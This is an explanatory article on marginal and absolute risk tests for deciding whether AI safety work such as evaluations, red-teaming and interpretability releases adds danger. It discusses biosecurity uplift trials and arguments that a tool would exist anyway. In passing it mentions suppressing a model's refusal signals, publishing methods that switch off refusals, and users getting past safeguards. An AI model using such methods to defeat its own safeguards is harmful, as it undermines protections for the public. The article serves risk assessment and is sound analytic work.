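# Marginal and absolute risk: how to judge whether AI safety work adds danger

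## What does it mean to say that safety work adds risk?

AI safety work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Some of this work can itself do harm, because knowledge and tools that help defenders often help attackers too. There are two common tests for whether such work should go ahead. An absolute risk test compares the total risk with a fixed limit. A marginal risk test measures only how much the work changes the risk, compared with what would have happened without it. The two tests often give different results for the same work.

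A safety intervention is any work that aims to make AI safer, and it can take several forms that can also help attackers. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a set of test questions about growing a dangerous virus may show an attacker which steps matter. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and an attack that leaks before the developer has fixed the weakness will work for anyone. An interpretability release publishes a method or data for understanding what happens inside a model, and someone who learns which internal signals make a model refuse harmful requests can try to suppress them. Open tools are programs anyone can download, such as software that searches other software for security flaws, and criminals can run the same search.

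The last of these worries appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. It warns more generally that well-intentioned research on society's defences may make risks worse, and treats the net effect of defensive AI work as an open question. Publication also tends to be permanent. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after posting them, or a set of test questions once people have copied it.

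### The two tests in symbols

Let R(act) be the risk over some period, say a year, if an actor goes ahead, and let R(not act) be the risk over the same period if the actor holds back. "Risk" here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, the definition that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take from technical standards. The tests are then:

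- Absolute test: R(act) ≤ T
- Marginal test: R(act) − R(not act) ≤ d

T is an absolute threshold, a limit that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The other limit, d, is the largest increase in risk that the decision-maker will tolerate. If d is zero, the work must not raise the risk, and if d is negative, the work must lower it.

The marginal test can be rearranged as R(act) ≤ R(not act) + d, so it also sets a ceiling on risk. But that ceiling rises and falls with the baseline, the situation the action is compared with. Suppose d is zero and other people's carelessness raises R(not act) from 2% to 5%. An act that leaves the world at 5% risk now passes, though it would have failed before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each new model could look safe enough next to the models already available while total risk climbs to an unacceptable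 level.

"Not act" also needs to be defined, because risk can be measured against different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists baselines in use, which include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rise in risk from 2.0% to 2.1% is therefore best reported as 0.1 percentage points, although it is also a relative increase of 5%.

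Risk may also have several parts. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as R_new − R_baseline, where each R is a list that covers safety, security, privacy, fairness and other matters. It ranks one system above another only if the first is no worse on any of the dimensions examined and better on at least one. Otherwise, the two can't be compared without further tests or assumptions. For example, a tool that lowers the risk of cyberattack but raises the risk of biological attack would need these before it could be ranked against the baseline.

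### Risk in the world and risk from one actor

"Absolute risk" can mean the total risk in the world from everything anyone does, or only the risk from one actor's work. Writers switch between these meanings. Williams and colleagues, for example, define it as the total amount of risk, but in a footnote they refer to the absolute risk "associated with a model".

Fixed risk limits in other industries mostly apply to a single actor. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and a UK nuclear industry rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Each limit applies to one aircraft or one plant, and does not loosen if a competitor has more accidents.

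The AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues that AI developers should be judged similarly. In the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, he imagines a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously does not make the staff's own conduct acceptable.

The marginal test, applied correctly, does not excuse them either. One such laboratory has about an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is about 21.4%. The second laboratory therefore adds about 10 percentage points, nearly as much as its whole risk taken alone. When harms overlap, the added risk can be much smaller than the risk taken alone. Krueger's footnote gives the extreme case in which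 two AI systems go rogue and either would have killed everyone, so the second makes no difference to the outcome.

For small probabilities, the relation between the quantities is roughly this:

marginal risk = the actor's own contribution − the part of it that would have happened anyway − the harm that the work prevents

A limit on the actor's own contribution leaves out both subtractions. People who prefer that limit think an actor is responsible for harm done through its work, even if someone else might have done the same harm, while people who prefer the marginal test care about how the world turns out.

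### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models, has written a set of tasks that show whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack. It is deciding whether to publish them. Attackers could use the tasks to choose or train a model, while defenders could use them to spot a dangerous model early and add safeguards. Without publication, the yearly chance of severe misuse is 2.0%. Publication raises it to 2.1% if we count only attackers' gains, but lowers it to 1.8% if we also count defenders' gains. These numbers and the limits in the table are invented.

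| Test | Figure for publishing | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on risk in the world | 1.8% | 1% | Fails |
| Ceiling on the evaluator's own contribution | 0.1% | 0.2% | Passes |
| Marginal test, attackers' gains only | +0.1 points | +0.05 points | Fails |
| Marginal test, attackers' and defenders' gains | −0.2 points | +0.05 points | Passes |

World risk would be 1.8% if the evaluator published the tasks and 2.0% if the evaluator withheld them, so both options exceed the 1% ceiling. The world is too dangerous by this standard, but the ceiling doesn't help the evaluator choose between the options. An evaluator who read it as "do nothing while the world is above 1%" would keep the tasks private, which is the riskier option. A limit of this kind makes more sense for a government, which can act on many sources of risk at once.

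The ceiling on the evaluator's own contribution gives the opposite answer. The 0.1% in the table assumes that no misuse involving the tasks would have happened without them. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of attackers using the tasks in misuse is 0.4%, and that 0.3 percentage points of this risk would have existed anyway through other means. The evaluator's own contribution is now 0.4%, which exceeds the limit, even though the world is no more dangerous than before and both marginal results stay the same.

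The two marginal results differ because only one counts the benefits. This might be a minor issue for most products, but it is central to judging a safety intervention, which is meant to bring R(act) below R(not act). An assessor who counts only attackers' gains will find that nearly all safety work adds risk. The benefits still need evidence. Here the defenders' gain is worth 0.3 points, but publication would raise the risk if the gain turned out to be below 0.1, and would fail the test if it were below 0.05. Defenders also benefit only if they use the tasks, and an evaluator who hopes to publish has a motive to assume that they will.

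### Where the term came from

Comparisons of this kind are older than modern AI; Williams and colleagues mention nuclear energy and transport. In AI policy, the term "marginal risk" became common during a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. According to the conference proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief by the researchers Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others had urged people to judge such models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then turned this advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

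Kapoor and colleagues were responding to a debate in which people talked past each other. Some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that an analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, give evidence of what open models add, judge how hard the addition would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They noted that the gaps did not make the studies wrong, but meant the studies could not on their own show that open models had increased the risk.

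When Kapoor and colleagues tried the framework on open models, they found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person. They also noted that the framework lacked a way to weigh benefits against risks, any account of what is lost by not releasing a model, and any treatment of risks nobody has thought of yet. The first two gaps matter a good deal when the same reasoning is applied to safety work.

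The US government took up the idea within months. The NTIA, an agency of the Department of Commerce, asked for comments on open models, and Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were among those who recommended a marginal analysis. Some of these organisations release open models, so they had an interest in the answer. The agency's report filled one of the gaps by defining marginal benefits alongside marginal risks. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandatory restrictions.

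Marginal risk is still poorly measured. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the counterfactual risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. Meanwhile, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, whereas mature safety-critical industries judge systems against acceptance criteria set in advance.

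### Why a difference is easier to estimate

Part of the appeal is practical, because to estimate an absolute risk, an analyst has to find every important route to the harm and put a probability on each. Koessler and colleagues explain that this is hard for advanced AI because there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to let risk estimates inform decisions without settling them, and to rely mainly on tests of what a model can do.

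A comparison can avoid some of this, because whatever is the same on both sides cancels out. If publication adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of misuse, it does so whether the background chance is 0.5% or 5%. Researchers can also run comparisons directly, for instance by giving a tool to only one of two groups and measuring how much better that group does.

Chen and colleagues make a related case for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace. Often no one knows which of the old decisions were correct. A court, for example, cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done on bail, and it may take years to discover that a supplier is bad. Their method avoids this problem by accepting the existing process as tolerable. Its weakness is that if the old process was dangerous, an equally dangerous system will pass.

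The background risk does not cancel when the added risk depends on it. Suppose that publication makes each attacker 5% more likely to succeed, rather than adding a fixed amount of risk. If the background chance of success is 0.5%, the increase is 0.025 percentage points, and if it is 5%, the increase is 0.25 points. An evaluator who tolerates an increase of up to 0.05 points would accept the first and reject the second, so they need to know the background chance. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add.

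Added risk is also hard to measure in advance. The NTIA pointed out that most research covers models already released, which helps establish a baseline but cannot measure how much risk a future model will add.

Cyberattacks happened before AI, so there is a baseline for measuring how much risk AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios such as an AI system escaping human control have no baseline in the ordinary sense. Measured against a world without AI, their marginal risk equals their absolute risk and is just as hard to estimate.

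## Which baselines are used, and how is the difference measured?

Assessors can judge a new AI model against a baseline of no modern AI, last year's models already in use, or a rival about to release something just as capable. The same model can look dangerous against one baseline and harmless against another. The most direct way to measure the difference from the chosen baseline is a trial in which some people get the model and others do not.

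Most writing on baselines is about releasing AI models, but safety work also requires choosing a baseline. An evaluator who wants to publish biology test questions could compare the result with a world that has no such questions, with the evaluator's own earlier questions, or with similar questions that someone else has already posted.

### The baselines in use

One baseline is human performance. The assessor compares how well a model and a person do a task, or how much a model and a human tutor help a novice. This helps the assessor judge whether a model could stand in for a rare expert. But a model less skilled than an expert can still add more risk than the expert would, because few attackers know an expert who is willing to help them, and a model can help thousands of people at once.

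Another baseline is the set of tools that people had at a fixed date. In May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy compared attackers with full access to a model to attackers with 2023-level online resources, and OpenAI's policy used the tools available in 2021. Both baselines appear in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time included Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The choice of year matters because "2023-level resources" could include GPT-4, a fairly capable model released in March 2023, unless the developer rules it out.

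A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version in 2024. This is relatively easy, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on them. But a developer who relies on this or any other comparison with what came before is treating the old level of risk as tolerable.

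A competitor's model is harder to use as a baseline, because the developer needs to know what that model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues point out that companies' public statements may be incomplete, rely on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate a model's performance. Companies may also keep some safeguards secret. Even a developer's own models are hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A developer that overestimates a rival's capabilities, or underestimates its safeguards, will make its own release look safer than it is. This is less of a problem if the rival model is open-weight, since the developer can test it directly.

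Finally, a developer could use a forecast of what will soon exist as the baseline. Koessler and colleagues consider it unclear whether risk estimates should account for systems that competitors are expected to build. They warn that doing so could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The forecast may also be wrong, and the developer can't check it before deciding. Even if the forecast is correct, some added risk remains. If a rival's equally capable model is six months away, releasing now gives attackers six months of access they would not otherwise have had.

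### One model scored against each baseline

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model helps novices with a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon. With the model, 15% of novices succeed. The developer will tolerate a rise of up to 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented.

| Baseline: what novices have instead of the new model | Success rate | Difference made by the new model | Verdict |
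|---|---|---|---|
| A human expert as a tutor | 25% | −10 points | Passes |
| Only the tools of 2023 | 5% | +10 points | Fails |
| The developer's previous model | 12% | +3 points | Fails |
| A competitor's current model | 14% | +1 point | Passes |
| A model that a competitor will probably release in six months | 18% | −3 points | Passes |

The model passes against three baselines and fails against two, although its success rate is 15% throughout. A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore often get the verdict they want.

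The meaning of the limit also varies by row. When the baseline is the tools of 2023, 2 points is the total increase allowed, however many models come out. When the baseline is the previous model, each release can add another 2 points, so small increases can add up. A developer who releases often and wants to keep the total rise small would need a much stricter limit for this comparison.

### Baselines with and without modern AI

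Jide Alaga and Michael Chen divide baselines into two types in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. In the table, the tools of 2023 are a pre-AI baseline, and the competitor's current model is a post-AI baseline if no other available model would help attackers more.

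Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. They recommend that developers specify the type clearly, share more information about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptable. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were still describing differences between developers' baselines.

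Only a post-AI baseline describes what would happen if the developer withheld its model, since doing so would not restore the conditions of 2023. In the example, novices could still use the competitor's model, and 14% of them would succeed, not 5%. A pre-AI baseline shows how far AI as a whole has raised the risk. This helps a government decide whether its defences are good enough, but it overstates how much one developer could reduce the risk by withholding one model.

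The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) draws a similar contrast between "static historical standards" and "marginal risk assessments". A developer using a static standard sets its threshold once and never adjusts it, whereas one using a marginal assessment looks at what its model adds to what is already possible.

Static standards are clear and consistent. They also prevent what the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost", where a new model seems to add little risk only because everyone's tools have improved. But a developer that keeps to a static standard could fall behind less careful rivals, and the Forum doubts that developers could sustain such standards without industry-wide agreement. Threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Marginal assessments adapt to these changes, but they let risk rise gradually, and one irresponsible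 release can shift the baseline for everyone. The Forum leaves the choice between the two approaches open.

The Forum uses the word "marginal" only for comparisons with what is possible now. A comparison with 2023 also measures a difference between two risks, but in practice it works much like an absolute threshold. In the example, 5% of novices succeed with the tools of 2023 and the allowed increase is 2 percentage points, so any model that raises the success rate above 7% fails, whatever competitors have released. This may be the main reason a fixed date appeals to people who like the simplicity of comparisons but worry about a moving baseline.

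### Points and percentages

A developer who reports a difference also has to choose between relative and absolute terms. A relative increase means little without the starting level. The success rate triples whether it rises from 5% to 15%, as in the example, or from 0.05% to 0.15%, but the first rise adds one success in every ten attempts and the second adds only one in every thousand.

Ratios are nevertheless common in research on AI misuse, partly because they allow comparisons between tasks of different difficulty. They can also understate a difference. If 50% of people can do a task unaided, even a perfect assistant can only double the success rate, which gives a ratio of 2. Reporting each group's success rate avoids both problems, because readers can then work out the difference in percentage points as well as the ratio.

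### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a given model or tool than without it. Researchers measure it much as they measure the effect of a drug. They recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices with little training in biology, and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The control group gets a specified set of tools, such as a search engine, and the treatment group gets the same tools plus the AI model. Everyone attempts the same task, which must be a harmless substitute for anything dangerous. Graders who don't know which group each person was in then score the work.

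People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't; they may be more motivated, for example, or better at finding information. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so the remaining gap between the groups is a fair estimate of the model's effect. Blind scoring prevents the scorers' expectations from influencing the result. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so these trials cannot be fully blind.

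Chance can still produce a gap between two groups, especially if the groups are small. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true effect. A wide interval means that the trial is consistent with very different effect sizes, whatever its headline result.

The tools available to the control arm are the baseline. This baseline is roughly pre-AI if the researchers block all AI models in that arm, and roughly post-AI if they allow last year's models.

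### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in a physical biology laboratory. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model producing a virus. They received safety training but were not taught how to do the tasks.

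The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every known tool based on a large language model (LLM), including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use LLMs before they learned which arm they were in.

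The main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the LLM arm, 4 out of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 out of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The LLM arm's success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −10 to +7. The trial did not find that LLMs helped, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

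This uncertainty was larger than the researchers had planned for. They had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would succeed, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest that the LLMs helped somewhat. In one task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the LLM arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, a gap of 13.5 points that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was 17 points and was significant. People with LLMs also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the LLM arm was ahead at 21 of them. They also combined the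 results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered beforehand.

If the control arm had also had access to the models of 2024, the trial would have measured only the effect of a year of progress. That would probably be smaller than the full effect of LLMs, unless the older models were useless or got in the way. The main effect was already too small to detect, and it almost certainly would have stayed that way. A reader might then have concluded that the new models were safe to release, but could not have concluded that AI makes no difference to novices.

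Blocking LLMs does not fully recreate the past either, because the control arm used the internet of 2025, which has more tutorials and videos than that of 2021 or 2023. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. A trial of this kind therefore does not measure any help the rest of the internet has added since a policy's baseline year.

### Trials on a computer or on paper

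Results look very different when all the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the test sets also had scores from experts who used the internet but no LLMs, and the novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of them. The study therefore uses a human baseline as well as a pre-AI one, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

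The design was looser than that of the laboratory trial. The researchers assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to one condition at random, but the other ten alternated between having LLMs and not having them. The researchers also trusted participants in the control condition to avoid AI summaries by using a particular search tab, and they could not rule out that someone had used an LLM elsewhere. Any such use would have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

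Both trials used models from around the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the gap. The kind of task seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In a written test, a novice can submit the model's answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to do the work by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

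If the control arm had used the previous year's models, the figure of 4.16 would probably have been considerably lower, since models were already good at biology tests before 2025. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial, and the researchers found that its release had no significant effect on the results. But only 11% of participants used it, so this is weak evidence that new models add little to slightly older ones.

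In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan attacks on paper. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The biological scenarios had 139 participants. Some people used an unreleased Amazon model, and others used an ordinary search engine. One group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

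The researchers decided in advance that "material uplift" meant a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch and for plans that they revised. The model met this standard for radiological scenarios but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. After the company added safeguards, the researchers repeated the tests and the model no longer met the standard. Because the standard is demanding, a finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out smaller effects.

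The study also shows that absolute and marginal measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. It set a fixed threshold for the quality of the model's instruction, which the model would exceed if experts rated at least 10% of cases as expert-level. In the biological scenarios, they rated 19% that highly. This was enough to cause concern, yet people who used the model did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine. If the control group had also had last year's chatbots, the improvement on radiological plans might have fallen below the 10% limit too, even though the model's users would have produced equally good plans.

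Anthropic's trials show the effect of the baseline more directly. Before releasing its Claude 4 models in May 2025, the company tested how well novices could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues report an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's policy required a comparison with 2023-level online resources. If both ratios refer to the same control group, people with Opus 4 did about 1.5 times as well as people with Sonnet 4 (2.53 ÷ 1.70), so giving the control group a model as good as Sonnet 4 would have cut the apparent uplift from 2.53 to about 1.5. These figures are imprecise because trials of this kind had only around 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. The results still contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections.

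The earliest trials are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with internet access alone and others with internet access plus an LLM. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, so a gap at least this large would be quite common if the LLM had no effect). But the LLMs dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

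### Better baselines need bigger trials

None of these trials gave the control group an earlier generation of AI models. Doing so would bring the baseline closer to the real alternative, but it would also make the difference smaller and harder to measure. For the invented model in the table, researchers would need about 140 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 2,000 per arm to detect the rise over the previous model, from 12% to 15%, and about 19,000 per arm to detect the rise over the competitor's model, from 14% to 15%.

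Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used a competitor's model as the baseline. The trial compared people using Beam, the company's new open-weight model, with people using Kimi K3. Each arm had ten people, and the difference was not significant. A trial this small would detect only a very large difference, so the result is weak evidence about whether Beam adds to the risk.

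A "not significant" result is therefore a poor reason to say that a model passes a marginal test, particularly with a post-AI baseline. The top of the confidence interval is a better guide. If a developer will tolerate a rise of up to 2 points, the whole interval should lie below 2 points. The laboratory trial would fail this check, because its interval for the main result extends to about +7 points. The trial was too small to show that the models were within such a limit, so failing the check doesn't mean they were dangerous.

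Researchers could also run a trial with three arms: one with the internet alone, one that also has last year's models, and one that also has the new model. This would show both how much AI in general has raised people's abilities and how much the new model adds. The trial would cost more, and comparing the new model with last year's would still need many participants. But if the developer published the success rate for each arm, it would be harder to choose whichever baseline made the added risk look smaller.

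### What these trials cannot show

Trials measure the average effect on their participants, but the people who matter most are rare. If one person in 500 had the talent and persistence to succeed at a very difficult task with a model's help, there would be only about a 14% chance that the 77 people in the LLM arm of the laboratory trial included even one such person. Skilled attackers are also absent, because Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than a few weeks of laboratory experience, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with completed degrees in the relevant field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. A small effect on novices therefore does not guarantee a small effect on people with such training.

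Volunteers also lack a real attacker's intentions. In the laboratory trial, they earned an hourly wage, followed the rules and could not ask anyone for help. They had 156 hours, while the attacker described in Anthropic's policy had funding and up to a year. These differences could bias the results either way, because a determined attacker might learn to get more out of a model than a student would, but might also find other sources of help and need the model less. Trials also hold the number of attackers fixed, so they cannot show whether AI encourages more people to try.

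The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, so they measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Causing actual harm also takes much more than succeeding at a task. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. In the Amazon study, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory.

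To turn uplift into risk, an assessor needs to know how often people attempt an attack and how likely they are to get past the other obstacles. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of one serious attempt, and the attacker has a 10% chance of overcoming every obstacle except the task in the trial. If a model raises success at that task from 5% to 15%, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, or by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of getting past the other obstacles is instead 50%, the same trial result raises the yearly chance by 0.5 points. An assessor with a limit of 0.2 points would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second, but could not tell from an uplift trial which case was real.

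## When is it sound to argue that the knowledge or tool would exist anyway?

Publishing a safety tool adds little risk if attackers already have something just as good. Often no such alternative exists yet, and the publisher argues instead that someone else would soon have produced one. Publication then gives attackers the capability earlier, and whether the argument is sound depends on how much earlier.

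### The case for asking what would happen otherwise

As the example of the evaluator's tasks showed, a crude ceiling on risk in the world can forbid an action that makes the world safer. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 3%, a 1% ceiling rules out a measure that would cut it to 2.5%. Without the measure, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 26% instead of 22%.

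The measure could still be a poor choice, since another might cut the risk to 1.5%. The 2.5% is also only an estimate. If the measure is a published tool, attackers can use it too, so the estimate depends on how many of their attacks would have happened without it. A publisher who assumes that nearly all those attacks would have happened anyway will conclude that almost anything is safe to publish.

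### Conditions for the argument

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, list three conditions under which an AI developer could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing the risk of misuse. The same conditions apply to publishing a safety tool when a similar one exists. The ratings in the table are theirs, and the examples are invented.

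| Condition | Rating | Example in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the alternative | Questionable | An obscure paper describes a way past a model's safeguards. A famous laboratory publishes the same method, and criminals hear of it for the first time. |
| Attackers can switch to the alternative easily | Questionable | A program that finds software flaws already exists, but it needs costly hardware and weeks of setting up. The new one runs on a laptop. |
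| Using both together gives attackers no extra benefit | Unlikely to hold | The existing program finds flaws, and the new one turns flaws into working attacks. |

These conditions can hold for some attackers and not for others. Suppose 100 attackers use a newly published tool. If 70 of them already knew about an older tool, and 80% of those 70 could have got it running, then 56 would have had something similar anyway and 44 would not. If the attackers are equally dangerous and the tools equally good, 44% of the harm is additional.

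Williams and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and at least four more conditions matter. One is that the alternative exists and works, which someone has to check. For example, an evaluator might justify publishing a set of virology questions by pointing to a similar set online that covers only textbook material and leaves out the practical problems that defeat most novices.

The alternative must also be about as good. The GovAI table assumes that the two models are equally capable, which will rarely be exactly true. Facts scattered across fifty papers are much less useful than a tested set of instructions, even if the papers contain every fact in the instructions.

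The argument also fails if harm grows with the number of sources or users, as it does with accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that bad health advice from AI models is likely to do more harm as more people use models that give it. Similarly, if two open red-teaming programs sometimes break into systems outside the test by mistake, each adds its own accidents, like Krueger's two careless laboratories. Harm usually doesn't grow when another source repeats a secret that every attacker already knows.

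Finally, the knowledge or tool must be one that would exist without the publisher's actions. Suppose a laboratory announces that it can switch off a model's refusals and will publish the method in a month. Other researchers, who now know that this is possible, work out the method within two weeks. By the time the laboratory publishes, the method exists elsewhere, but only because of the announcement. The right comparison is with a world in which the laboratory announced nothing.

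### "Someone would find it soon"

If the knowledge is not yet available elsewhere, publishing it gives attackers a head start whose length depends on how soon someone else would have found and released it.

Let p be the chance that this happens in a given year if it has not happened already, and assume that p is the same every year. The chance that the knowledge is still unavailable after t years is (1 − p)^t. Adding up this chance over all future time gives the average wait:

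expected head start = ∫₀^∞ (1 − p)^t dt = 1 / (−ln(1 − p))

If p is 5.7%, then −ln(0.943) is about 0.0587, and the expected head start is about 17 years. If p is 20%, it is about 4.5 years. A few very long waits pull these averages up, so the median waits are shorter, at about 12 years and three years. The average wait would be six months only if p were about 86%. A publisher who argues that someone else would find the knowledge soon therefore needs evidence of a high rate of rediscovery.

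The total harm depends on the length of the head start. Suppose publication adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of severe misuse until the knowledge would have come out anyway. A 17-year head start then adds about 1.7 points in total, and a 4.5-year one adds about 0.45.

A publisher who discounts a tool's harm because someone else would have released it anyway should also discount its benefit to defenders. If an equally good tool would have come out a month later, publishing now gives both attackers and defenders only one extra month of use.

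### How often people rediscover software flaws

The best data on rediscovery come from computer security. Governments sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them for spying, and critics worry that others will find the same flaws. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how often this happens.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed a private group's stockpile of more than 200 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. The exploits covered the years 2002 to 2016. Other people found and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the stockpile's flaws per year, but the yearly rate varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

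The same study estimates that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its initial discovery, which conflicts with the 17-year head start. At a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13.5%, more than twice the 5.76%. The 5.76% is a median, so a few years with many discoveries hardly affect it, while the average life comes from a survival model fitted to 127 exploits. The average life is the better guide to a head start because it estimates the waiting time directly.

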